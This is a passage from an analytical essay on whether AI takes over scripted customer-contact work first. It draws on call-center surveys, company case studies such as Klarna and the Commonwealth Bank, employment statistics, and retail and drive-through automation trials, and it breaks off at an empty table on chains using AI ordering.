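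Centers also set targets for the length of calls, and their software records how long each agent takes. Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe (2007) found in *The Global Call Centre Report* that calls at a typical center lasted 3 minutes and 10 seconds on average, with little variation across 17 countries. Supervisors listen in to check that agents follow the rules. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) write in *Making call center jobs better* that call centers are also known for tightly controlled breaks and intense performance pressure.

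Agents don't always follow a script as its author intended. *Language as raw material, scripts as tools and conversations as product* (Alarcón, Ubalde and Heyman, 2020) cites research in which agents used scripts flexibly and even as protection against mistreatment at work. In the outsourced Spanish centers the paper studied, unions argued that job grades should depend on how far an agent may depart from the script, and job classifications there came to include this criterion. Spain therefore has something close to a direct measure of scripting, which O*NET lacks.

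### How common scripts and discretion were

The Global Call Center Project surveyed managers in the mid-2000s, well before language models. For the American part, Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2004), in *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004*, interviewed managers at 472 centers. Only 15% of the centers made substantial use of scripted texts, but the share varied greatly by type of center. The first five types in the table are in-house centers, which serve their own company's customers.

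| Type of center | Rely heavily on scripts | Let agents handle unexpected requests | Working time monitored electronically | Typical yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | 11% | 66% | 36% | $45,075 |
| Business and IT services | 6% | 56% | 54% | $42,000 |
| Telecommunications | 11% | 58% | 51% | $31,779 |
| Financial services | 8% | 65% | 45% | $30,754 |
| Retail | 20% | 48% | 37% | $25,021 |
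| Subcontractors | 46% | 39% | 73% | $25,519 |

Agents without a script did not always have much freedom in how they worked. Only 25% of managers said their agents had much discretion over their daily tasks, and 29% said the same about the pace of work. If scripting includes fixed steps as well as fixed wording, far more than 15% of these centers had scripted jobs.

The international survey covered almost 2,500 centers with about 475,000 workers. On average, managers rated workers' discretion over pace, methods, breaks and replies to customers at 2.6 out of 5. By Holman and colleagues' definition, 49% of centers in Canada, Ireland, Britain and the United States offered low-discretion jobs. The share was 29% in countries with stronger labor regulation, such as Germany and Sweden, and 75% in India.

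Low discretion is a poor measure of scripting, as India also shows. *Ownership Status Matters* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2006) reports that agents in Indian centers serving American customers worked under closer monitoring than agents at American subcontractors but were less obliged to follow a script. A researcher who used low discretion to rank centers by scripting would therefore put the Indian ones near the top, higher than a count of scripts would place them.

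In most countries, subcontractors gave agents less freedom than in-house centers did. Companies tend to outsource their more routine work, and they often specify the procedures in the contract because they can't supervise the work directly. Batt and colleagues could not tell whether agents had less freedom because the work was simpler or because the subcontractors had chosen to compete on cost.

Outsourced work differs from in-house work in several ways that could affect automation. American subcontractors paid workers little more than half as much as centers for large business customers did, so each hour of work that AI replaces there saves less money. But a client can reduce its order without laying off its own employees. Subcontractors in the American survey also lost 51% of their staff a year, so many could shrink quickly by not hiring. If AI took over outsourced calls first, scripting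 would therefore be only one possible reason.

### What phone menus and websites had already taken

By 2004, 37% of the American centers had interactive voice technology, which answers a call with a recorded menu. A caller who wants a bank balance presses 1, types in an account number and hears a synthetic voice read out the amount. As with the dial telephone, the customer does part of the work, in this case by choosing the option that matches the request. A menu is little help when the request doesn't clearly match an option, such as "I think I paid twice, but one of them might have been for my mother".

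Phone menus were more common where work was more standardized. In the international survey, 40% of centers serving the general public had them, compared with 25% of those serving businesses, and the public-serving centers also gave their agents less discretion. This fits the prediction that scripted work is automated first, but the public-serving centers were also larger and handled more calls, so a menu would have paid for itself sooner there even if scripting made no difference.

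Websites then let customers track parcels, reset passwords and change addresses themselves. Most people who still called about these tasks either could not use the website or had a problem that its form did not cover. Even the scripted calls that remained needed someone who could understand the caller.

### A contact from start to finish

Suppose a customer calls an energy company because the latest bill is twice the usual amount. A voice system built on a language model asks the customer to explain the problem in ordinary speech. It then has to identify the caller, perhaps by matching the telephone number and sending a code by text message. This step is usually fully scripted, because an error could give a stranger access to the account.

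The system looks up the bill and finds that the last meter reading was an estimate. It asks the customer for the current reading, enters it, and tells them the corrected amount. The contact can end there if the company allows the system to issue a new bill. If the system can only give information, it has answered the question, but someone else must still correct the bill.

The same call could also go to a person if the correction exceeds the amount the system may approve, the reading makes no sense, or the customer asks for a person or mentions being unable to pay because their husband has just died. The system should then transfer the call with a summary of what it has already checked. If the transfer is poor, the customer has to start again, and the agent spends as long on the call as if the AI had never answered.

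Contacts that AI can finish by itself generally have one correct outcome, which the system can reach with the records and permissions it has. Examples are tracking an order, returning an item within the allowed period and changing an address. AI is more likely to transfer disputed charges, requests for an exception, suspected fraud and complaints about an earlier contact to a human agent.

This division differs from the one between scripted and unscripted work. A bank may script every question in a fraud call and still want a person to take it, because a mistake could empty a customer's account. Few companies have a script for a customer who asks which of two laptops is better for editing photos, but a model with the product descriptions can give a useful answer.

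### What a resolution rate counts

Companies often report a resolution rate, the share of contacts that AI resolves without a person, but the term has no standard definition. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged for each resolution by Fin, its customer service agent. It counted a chat as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more. That count includes some customers who were satisfied and some who gave up.

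The choice of total matters too. In this invented example, a company receives 1,000 contacts:

1. It sends 200 of them, such as reports of fraud, straight to people. AI answers the other 800.
2. Of those 800, 600 end without a transfer. The company reports a resolution rate of 600/800, or 75%.
3. Of the 600 customers, 100 gave up and another 100 call back the next day because the answer was wrong or incomplete. AI has therefore completed 400 of the original 1,000 contacts, or 40%.
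4. The 400 completed contacts were easy and would have taken an agent 3 minutes each. The other 600 take 8 minutes each. AI has saved 1,200 minutes out of 6,000, or 20% of the working time.

All these percentages describe the same system. The last is closest to what "more completely" means in the scripting prediction and is the hardest for an outsider to obtain. It will usually be well below the advertised rate if AI handles the short contacts.

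Human agents don't complete every call either. American managers in the 2004 survey said that 72% of calls were complete when the customer hung up, and that the figure was 58% in centers for large business customers. A fair comparison would apply the same test to AI and human agents, such as whether the customer contacted the company again about the same problem within a week.

### A sales call split between AI and people

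In a field experiment that Jia, Luo, Fang and Liao published in 2023, AI took only the scripted part of calls at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. The company's agents first had to find out whether a person had any interest, and many people didn't answer or hung up. The agents then had to persuade the interested people, who asked all kinds of questions.

Fox School of Business' *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 agents that randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to one of two versions of a call. In one, a conversational bot followed a script to identify interested customers, and then a human agent took over. In the other, people did both parts.

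According to a second summary from the Fox School of Business, the agents who worked with the bot answered 2.33 times as many questions outside their training and sold almost twice as many cards. The summary attributes the whole increase in sales to the agents' more creative answers. This explanation is less certain than the increase, because the researchers randomized the use of the bot but not the agents' creativity. Agents may also have sold more because the bot spared them the hang-ups and they were less tired.

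The benefits went mainly to the best agents. *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes interviews in which skilled agents said the work had become harder but they were more efficient and in better spirits. They used the longer conversations to develop new sales scripts. Less skilled agents felt overwhelmed, because nearly every customer they now spoke to was seriously interested and had difficult questions. Luo and colleagues write that all groups did better with AI, but the weaker agents reported less success in persuading customers. Any gain they had was certainly much smaller.

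Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite in technical support, where the least skilled agents gained most. This is probably because the support tool suggested good answers during difficult conversations, while the telemarketing bot handled the easy conversations and left people to manage the difficult ones without help.

The experiment shows that a company can separate the scripted part of a single call from the rest and make more sales by doing so. It does not test whether AI takes over scripted work first, because the researchers and the company decided in advance which part of the call to give AI.

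### Four companies' records

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Salesforce, an American business software company, announced that AI had taken over a large share of their customer service. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the ride-hailing company Uber announced job cuts. The figures for Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank come from the companies' announcements and their executives' public remarks. Uber's figures come from Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026).

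| Company | What it automated | Effect it claimed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, February 2024 | Chats about refunds, returns, cancellations and similar requests | AI handled two-thirds of chats in its first month and did the work of 700 agents | In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again |
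| Commonwealth Bank, July 2025 | Incoming calls, with a voice bot | 2,000 fewer calls a week, which made 45 jobs unnecessary | In August 2025 the bank apologized and reversed the cuts |
| Salesforce, September 2025 | Questions from users of its software | AI handled about half of conversations, and support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000 | In October 2025 it introduced Agent Script, with which companies can fix some of an AI agent's steps in advance |
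| Uber, July 2026 | Not specified | No figure for AI's share of the work; Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs | No correction known |

The Australian case shows how a system can answer calls without reducing the need for staff. The bot may well have handled the calls the bank credited it with, but the bank's union said that the number of calls was rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank then conceded that it had not considered everything relevant when it judged the 45 jobs unnecessary.

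Klarna kept its AI assistant but wanted customers to be able to reach a person whenever they chose, a narrower correction than many people assumed. In late 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna had originally announced that requests took under two minutes on average, down from eleven. If the AI received the easier requests, this comparison overstates how much faster it was. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries that Klarna reported is more informative, since a wrong answer usually leads to another contact.

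Klarna and Salesforce both had reasons to present their results favorably. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Salesforce sells the kind of AI agent it was using. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of support employees into other jobs, so the reduction in support staff does not equal the number of people who lost their jobs.

Uber's announcement gives the least information about what AI can do. Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, told staff that it had "made some strides" with AI but was too complex and siloed to benefit fully. She wrote, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." In the passages Bloomberg quotes, she does not claim that AI was already doing the work of the people who were leaving. Uber also told remote employees in the division to move to an office, which suggests it had several aims.

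Her memo is still relevant to scripting, because Uber had to standardize the work before AI could do it. If teams handle the same complaint in different ways, an AI agent has no single procedure to follow. This supports the view that a procedure helps, but Uber was creating the procedure in order to use AI. CX Today, a trade publication, says the main risk is cutting human agents before the company's knowledge, data, processes and arrangements for passing customers to a person are ready.

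### Whether scripted contacts went first

None of these companies has published both how tightly it had scripted each type of contact and when AI took it over. Klarna comes closest to supporting the prediction, because refunds, returns and cancellations follow fixed rules at most companies. The Commonwealth Bank's bot probably started with simple inquiries too, but it is impossible to say whether the same is true at Uber.

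Salesforce fits the scripting explanation less well. Questions about business software vary widely, and support engineers can't answer many of them from a script. But the company had extensive customer documentation, and its AI could use this codified knowledge without scripts written for human agents.

Even Klarna's record does not show whether scripting or volume better predicts which contacts AI handles first. Companies script their most frequent requests because the work helps with many calls, and they would automate the same requests first for the same reason. To separate the two factors, a company could compare a rare but fully scripted contact, such as closing the account of a customer who has died, with a frequent but unscripted one, such as a complaint about slow internet. If AI took over the slow-internet calls first, volume would seem to matter more. A fair test would also have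 to account for the consequences of a mistake, which are greater when closing a dead customer's account.

The evidence from within companies therefore supports a modest version of the prediction. AI often starts with standard requests, most of which probably have a script. But AI doesn't seem to need a script where there is good documentation, and companies may still have people handle fully scripted calls when an error would be serious.

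### The work left to agents

When AI takes the short, simple contacts, the average contact that reaches a person becomes longer and harder. In the example of the 1,000 contacts, agents' average call length would rise from 6 minutes to 8, even though no individual call took longer. A manager who kept the old target for call length would conclude that the staff had become slower.

Agents also lose the easy calls, which help beginners learn and give everyone else a chance to recover. The less skilled telemarketers asked for more training and wanted to learn from better colleagues. Losing easy calls may be especially difficult for subcontractors. In the international survey, their new agents received 14 days of training and took about 14 weeks to become fully competent, compared with 20 days and 20 weeks at in-house centers, partly because the subcontractors' work was simpler.

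Workers who take on harder work do not always gain more freedom. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes customer service agents in India whose software monitored calls, predicted the customer's problem and suggested solutions on screen. The software also warned agents when a conversation sounded emotional or they were speaking too fast. Some employers told agents to treat these prompts as advice. Others expected agents to follow them except in extreme circumstances, although agents at both kinds of company had seen the software give wrong recommendations.

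Agents liked typing less, and some reported less eye and wrist strain. But they also spent less time working out why a customer had called, which had been one of the more demanding parts of the job. Where agents had to follow the prompts, AI had in effect given them a new script that could cover conversations too varied for an ordinary decision tree.

The contacts AI leaves to agents may require judgment, but employers decide whether agents can use it. In the 2004 survey, only 39% of American subcontractors let their agents handle unexpected requests, and subcontractors also relied on scripts more than other centers did. If AI takes the scripted calls, subcontractors will have to give agents more authority than most did in 2004, or agents will have to transfer many of the difficult calls a second time.

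## Call center employment since 2022

A company can hand many of its calls to AI and still need as many people, as the Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts showed. The available counts seem to conflict on whether call centers as a whole have lost jobs. Call centers worldwide employ fewer people than they did in 2023, but the industry in the Philippines, the largest hub for outsourced calls, has reported growth every year.

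### A global decline

Global call center headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Of the 70 quarters since 2009 that Revelio examined, only the latest eight ended with a lower headcount than a year earlier, and the most recent year-over-year drop was the steepest. The decline is still slow compared with the earlier loss of telephone operator jobs. When an American city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators fell by at least half almost at once.

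Revelio compared call center headcount in middle-income countries with other office and administrative jobs. The two moved in step until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Afterwards, call center headcount stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar work kept growing. This is the best evidence for the scripting prediction at the level of a whole occupation, because a weak national economy or broad cuts to office work should have hurt the other office jobs too.

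This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scripting, however. Call center work also consists almost entirely of speech and text and leaves recordings, which may make it easier to automate. In many of these countries, call centers also depend on foreign clients, while bookkeepers are more likely to work for local firms, so a drop in foreign orders would mainly affect call centers. The counts are somewhat uncertain too, because Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles and has to estimate how many agents don't have one.

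The decline began in high-income countries. Newsway's *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (2026), a Korean news report, describes a similar finding by Goldman Sachs that job growth since the second half of 2022 has slowed more in industries with high exposure to AI, including call centers. The bank found this pattern most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States.

### Growth in the Philippines

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the industry expand. He cites figures from the Philippine industry association, reported in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, that show employment rising every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubling, to about 2 million.

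The association counts jobs across the whole outsourcing industry, including IT services, although Slok calls them call center jobs. In 2025, the industry employed 1.89 million people, of whom 1.68 million worked in its contact center segment (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). That segment also includes accounting, human resources, and "trust and safety" work, such as removing abusive posts from social media. The number of people answering calls could therefore fall while the segment grows. The published totals don't show whether this has happened.

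The growth in the Philippines is also small enough that it could easily coexist with a global decline, especially if some of the jobs moved there from other countries. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Cavell of 15.3 million human agents worldwide in 2025. The Philippine segment added about 60,000 workers that year, or 0.4% of Cavell's total.

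Philippine growth has also slowed. The industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, growing by an average of just under 8% a year, but it grew by less than 4% in 2025. In July 2026, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) described rising export revenue but weakening employment growth. The same month, the industry association lowered its 2028 jobs target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end of that range is below the number employed in 2025. The association's president blamed AI adoption, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries.

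Slok attributes the growth to AI making each contact cheaper, so that companies serve more customers through more channels. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. In the Philippines, contact center revenue rose 6.9% in 2025 while employment rose about 4%, so revenue per worker grew by only about 3%, which higher prices alone could explain. When the contact center association asked executives what had driven growth, they ranked AI and other new technology third, after more work from existing clients and contracts with new ones.

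The industry was also growing long before language models. According to World Bank figures reported in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), Philippine exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023. AI could have slowed this growth considerably without stopping it.

Slok also points to unemployment, which fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026, and from around 7% to 6% in India. He argues that these two countries should be the first to show any large loss of white-collar jobs. But national unemployment is too broad a measure to detect job losses in one industry. The Philippine industry employs roughly 4% of the country's labor force, so if it cut a tenth of its jobs and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The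 effect would be even harder to see in India. A rough estimate in the discussion of the online essay *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts India's call center workforce at about 1.6 million, well under 1% of its labor force.

### American customer service jobs

The United States has better official data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of customer service representatives every year, and the discussion of the same essay lists the estimates.

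| Year | Customer service representatives | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,707,040 | |
| 2017 | 2,767,790 | +2.2% |
| 2018 | 2,871,400 | +3.7% |
| 2019 | 2,919,230 | +1.7% |
| 2020 | 2,833,250 | −2.9% |
| 2021 | 2,787,070 | −1.6% |
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | +3.3% |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | −0.7% |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | −4.6% |

Employment fell by 5.3% between 2022 and 2024, and the drop in 2024 was the largest in these years. But it had also fallen by 4.5% between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2024 figure is still slightly above the one for 2016. In April 2026, the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) put employment at 2,753,000. If that figure comes from the same series, the decline has stopped for now. The Bureau combines three years of employer surveys in each estimate, so a sudden change takes time to appear.

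Many customer service representatives work outside call centers, for example at a counter. Private counts use different definitions. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a CMP Research count of 2,595,750 frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, below the level the Bureau had projected for 2034. The comparison is only meaningful if CMP Research and the Bureau count the same jobs. Simple AI sells AI agents to call centers.

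Telemarketing is closer to purely scripted work, because many telemarketers read from a text. The Bureau counts telemarketers separately, and their number had been falling for years before 2022, as the government let people opt out of sales calls and phones began to block unknown callers. A further fall after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of language models.

It is also unclear whether customer service has done worse than other American office work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together lost jobs over the previous three years, although the economy was growing and these industries usually add jobs outside recessions. In middle-income countries, call centers fell behind office work that was still expanding, but in the United States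 much other office work was shrinking too.

Employment of early-career workers had fallen substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer support, according to ADP Research's summary of the 2025 version of a study by Stanford economists, which used records from the payroll company ADP. Prior scripting can explain the decline in customer support but not the one in software development. If young workers' employment fell in both at about the same time, exposure to AI explains the pattern better than scripting does.

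The 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) adds a result that may matter for call centers. Across all occupations, the employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is mostly confined to workers aged 22 to 25, but it extends to workers up to about age 30 in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Experience may therefore protect workers less in these occupations, perhaps because an agent who follows a fixed procedure gains little from a fifth year of practice.

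### What managers report

Surveys of managers suggest a modest effect so far. In a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, only 21% said their organization had reduced the number of human agents because of AI (Gibson 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organizations had cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months. If all the organizations were the same size and the others had made no such cuts, the total reduction would be 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5% of all agents.

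The share of organizations making cuts has hardly changed. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 leaders had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. In the newer survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to do so within 18 months.

These answers depend on what managers attribute to AI. Gartner also reported in April 2026 that 63% of service leaders were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing everyone who left. That is three times the share who said they had cut jobs because of AI. The questions came from different surveys, and some of the unfilled positions may have nothing to do with AI. But a manager who leaves positions empty because a chatbot has taken the easy requests may not count this as an AI job cut. A company that sends fewer calls to a subcontractor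 might not report one either, since the agents who lose work are the subcontractor's employees.

### Fewer hires instead of layoffs

Call center agents rarely stay long. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* uses a US government survey that followed about 9,000 people born between 1980 and 1984 until 2022. About 8% of them had worked in a call center, but only 1.3% to 1.7% were doing so at any given time. The median stay was less than a year, and only about a quarter of those who left a call center job or had held one ever returned to call center work.

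With so many people leaving, a company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Suppose a center has 1,000 agents and 40 leave every month. It has to hire 720 people over 18 months to keep its staff constant. To cut the staff by 16.7%, the average in Gartner's survey, it can hire 553 instead. No agent loses a job, but the center hires 167 fewer people.

Managers seem to prefer this method. In the survey of 275 leaders, 45% reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, and 20% used forced reductions. The freezes were probably short or partial, since a center like the one in the example would lose more than half its agents in 18 months if it hired nobody. According to Gartner (2026), 31% of leaders had made or were planning AI-related layoffs through the first quarter of 2027, and 85% were giving their remaining agents more responsibilities.

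Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-exposed occupations generally, using payroll data to measure how often young workers joined and left employers. Since 2022, departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the gap in employment comes from weaker hiring. Layoff counts would miss most of this gap and would make call centers look safer than occupations with long careers, where employers that want to shrink quickly have to dismiss people.

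The loss of these openings may matter most where a call center is one of the few ways into office work. According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio, the jobs most exposed to automation in lower-income countries have given many women and young people their first office job. Revelio also found that only 10.8% of former agents who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

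### Buying scripted work by the contact

A script also makes work easier to outsource, which could speed up automation even if the AI doesn't need the script. A retailer can more easily hire a subcontractor to answer questions about late parcels than to provide "good service", because it can specify the steps, estimate the minutes per call, and check recordings against the procedure. It can then agree on a price for each contact.

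The retailer can then compare that price with what an AI supplier charges per resolution. If the AI is cheaper, the retailer can send some of its calls there and order fewer from the subcontractor. It doesn't have to dismiss any of its own employees or pay severance, although a contract with a guaranteed minimum volume may delay the change. In an in-house department, the same agents may handle parcels, complaints and special requests, so the company has to work out what the parcel calls cost and reorganize the rest of the job before it can save anything.

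The first part of this argument has good support, since subcontractors in the 2004 American survey relied on scripts much more than in-house centers did. There is less evidence that outsourced calls go to AI sooner. Revelio reports that TP, one of the largest subcontractors, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The chief executive of TaskUs, another subcontractor, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. These are ambitions, and TP's target doesn't separate the savings expected from AI from the rest.

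A subcontractor's incentive to automate depends on how the client pays. If the subcontractor charges by the hour, an AI that halves the hours also halves its revenue, so it has reason to automate slowly. If it charges for each resolved contact, it can keep the savings until the client negotiates a lower price. Two subcontractors with identical scripts could therefore automate at different speeds.

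### Whether offshore work goes first

One commenter on *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* expects AI to replace offshore agents first. The commenter argues that many of these agents do over the phone what the company's website already does, for people who dislike using it, and have to pass any real decision to someone in the United States. This is a version of the scripting prediction in which the agents with the least discretion are the easiest to replace.

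The decline in Revelio's data began in high-income countries, while employment in the Philippines kept rising. So far, this counts against the claim that offshore jobs would decline first. It is weaker evidence about outsourcing in general, because high-income countries have subcontractors too, and some offshore centers belong to the companies they serve. A proper test would compare in-house and outsourced agents who handle the same kind of contact in the same country.

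Cheap labor is one plausible reason for the order. Rogelberg gives average pay of about $2,866 a month for an American call center worker and a range of roughly $243 to $1,948 for a Filipino one. Suppose an AI system costs $500 a month per agent and can handle half of each agent's contacts. It would save $1,433 in wages for the American agent, a net gain of $933. For a Filipino agent who earns $600, it would save $300, a net loss of $200. The real difference is smaller, because clients pay a subcontractor for managers, offices and profit as well as wages. Sellers cites a Gartner forecast that by 2030 an AI resolution will cost more than many offshore agents cost today.

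In that case, the low pay that usually comes with tightly scripted work can delay automation, even though the script makes the work technically easier to automate. This protection would last only while workers cost less than the system. In the example, it ends once the system costs less than $300 a month per agent, which happens sooner at a large center because it spreads the setup costs over more calls.

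Relocation could produce the same pattern. If a company closes a center in Ohio and opens one in Manila, American employment falls before Philippine employment even if AI handles no calls. AI may even encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is also easier to trade. Fortune cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. By analogy, software that drafts replies in fluent English could let a company hire agents it would previously have rejected for their English.

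The Stanford study can't rule out outsourcing as a cause of lost call center jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for outsourcing by looking only at jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers still did worse in those more exposed to AI, so outsourcing is unlikely to be the whole explanation across the economy. But call center agents can work from almost anywhere, so this test is little help in estimating how many American customer service jobs went to AI and how many went abroad.

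Relocation can't easily explain the fall in Revelio's global total, however, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila is still included in it. Some jobs must have disappeared, whether because AI took over the work, customers used websites, or companies offered less service. Automation may also follow relocation. A company might first use AI to move its scripted calls to cheaper agents abroad, then automate the same calls when the software becomes cheaper than those agents. The script would make both steps easier, but at the first step it would create jobs offshore.

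## Retail and fast-food work

Many shop and restaurant workers follow scripts, but unlike call center agents they also lift, scan, cook and hand things over. A language model could therefore take over only part of their work, however tightly the employer scripts it.

### The tasks of a store job

The table divides store work into six tasks, based partly on the duties listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*. The scripting entries are judgments about a typical chain store, and individual stores differ.

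| Task | How scripted it usually is | Needs hands or presence | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Often word for word | Presence indoors, only a voice at a drive-through | Mostly employees, with AI voices at some drive-throughs |
| Advising | Rarely, apart from offers of extras | Only to show or fetch a product | Employees, websites and chatbots |
| Scanning | Fixed steps | Hands | Cashiers, or customers at self-checkout |
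| Taking payment | Fixed steps | Hands for cash | Cashiers, card readers and apps |
| Stocking | Fixed places for the goods | Hands | Employees |
| Handling exceptions | Fixed rules for returns and age checks, judgment for disputes | Usually presence | Employees |

Scanning groceries and stocking shelves are both physical and fairly scripted, but only scanning has moved away from employees on a large scale, because customers will do it themselves but won't stock shelves. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, also relied on people for stocking. Checking a customer's age before selling alcohol is about as scripted as a task can be, but stores usually leave it to an employee because selling to a minor is illegal.

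One person may do all six tasks in a shift, so it isn't enough to ask whether the job has a script. *Dimensions of Job Scripting in Services Organisations* (1991) proposes several measures, including the share of working time spent in a script and how much the worker can ad-lib within it. A supermarket cashier on a busy Saturday would spend much of the shift in a script, with little room to ad-lib. A furniture salesperson might use a script only for the greeting and the offer of a store card.

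### What McDonald's scripted

The sociologist Robin Leidner studied work at McDonald's for her book *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993). In a passage that Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk* quotes, she wrote that the corporation had settled "almost every decision about how to do crew people's tasks" in advance. Counter workers followed six steps: greet the customer, take the order, assemble it, present it, receive payment, and thank the customer and ask them to come again. About half of this script is talk and the rest is physical work.

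Some workers resented the script and the uniform. Others liked that the routine simplified the job and gave them some protection against unpleasant customers, as scripts did for some call center agents.

But the script controlled only the worker's side of the conversation. A customer might order before the greeting was over, ask what was in the sauce, or change a drink after paying. Chan and Chandra Sagaran (2019) analyzed recordings from a fast-food counter and found that the exchanges varied despite the script, as servers and customers worked out their roles. Yamauchi and Hiramoto likewise argue that staff and customers produce the routine together as they talk, and that learning a script isn't enough. A worker therefore had to keep judging which step the conversation had reached and whether to go back. Older software could rarely do this in spontaneous speech, which helps explain why people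 still took orders after decades of scripting.

### Self-checkout

Stores automated the checkout without solving this problem. Barcodes, which American supermarkets began scanning in 1974, had already reduced the cashier's main task to passing each product over a reader. At a self-checkout machine, the customer does this instead. The machine looks up the price, a scale often checks that the bagged item has the expected weight, and a card reader takes the payment. If something doesn't match, the machine stops and calls an attendant.

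None of this requires a language model. The customer also doesn't have to be as fast as a cashier, because the store doesn't pay for the customer's time. If a cashier needs one minute for a basket and a customer needs three, self-checkout triples the time per basket but still saves the store a minute of wages, less the cost of the machine and the attendant.

Scripting made retail and fast-food work easier to hand to customers, because an untrained person can do a task that consists of a few fixed steps. Telephone companies did the same with dialing. Forecasts based only on which tasks a machine can perform will miss this shift of work to customers.

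Some chains later cut back on self-checkout. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed it from about 12,000 stores to reduce "shrink", or stock lost to theft, damage and mistakes. Booths, a small supermarket chain in northern England, had removed it from nearly all its stores the year before, saying customers found the machines slow and impersonal. Cashiers had discouraged theft by handling every item, although preventing theft was not a step in their procedure, and this protection was lost when the steps were automated.

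### Cashier jobs

The United States had about 3.1 million cashiers in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to fall by 200,600, or about 6%, by 2035, while total employment grows by about 3%. Cashiers top the Bureau's list of *Occupations with the largest job declines*, partly because there are so many of them. The Bureau attributes the decline to online shopping and to technology such as self-checkout.

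Language models seem to have changed this outlook very little so far. In its projections for 2020 to 2030, made before ChatGPT existed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 3.04 million cashiers in 2030. Its current projections imply about 3.01 million that year, if the decline is spread evenly over the decade.

As in call centers, employers could make the whole reduction by leaving some vacancies unfilled. The Bureau expects the occupation to lose about 20,000 jobs a year but to have 521,300 openings a year, all to replace people who leave it.

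### Drive-through ordering

Of the tasks in a store, taking drive-through orders comes closest to a pure test of scripted speech. The conversation is short, the menu limits what the customer can buy, and the worker's lines are largely fixed. The worker and customer can't see each other, so the task doesn't require a body. The setting makes it difficult, however. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) calls working the headset the hardest job in the restaurant at dinner, because one person takes orders from a whole line of cars over road noise.

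McDonald's began testing AI order-taking in 2021 and worked on it with IBM, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*. It ended the trial in 2024 and removed the system from more than 100 restaurants, Morris (2024) reported in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*. The company said there had been "successes to date" but that it wanted to explore other voice systems. In Restaurant Business' view, the technology wasn't ready, given the range of dialects and ordering styles across some 13,600 American restaurants.

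Taco Bell expanded its use of drive-thru voice AI as McDonald's withdrew. In July 2024, Taco Bell's owner planned to bring the technology to hundreds of restaurants by the end of that year (Morris 2024, *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*). A year later, the chain was having doubts after episodes such as a man ordering 18,000 cups of water. A human order-taker can recognize such a prank without a rule limiting the number of waters. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) reported that employees were still monitoring nearly every AI order and called the result an "illusion of automation".

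By late 2026 several chains were well past the trial stage, but the largest was not.

| Chain | Extent of AI ordering | Published results |
|---|---|---|
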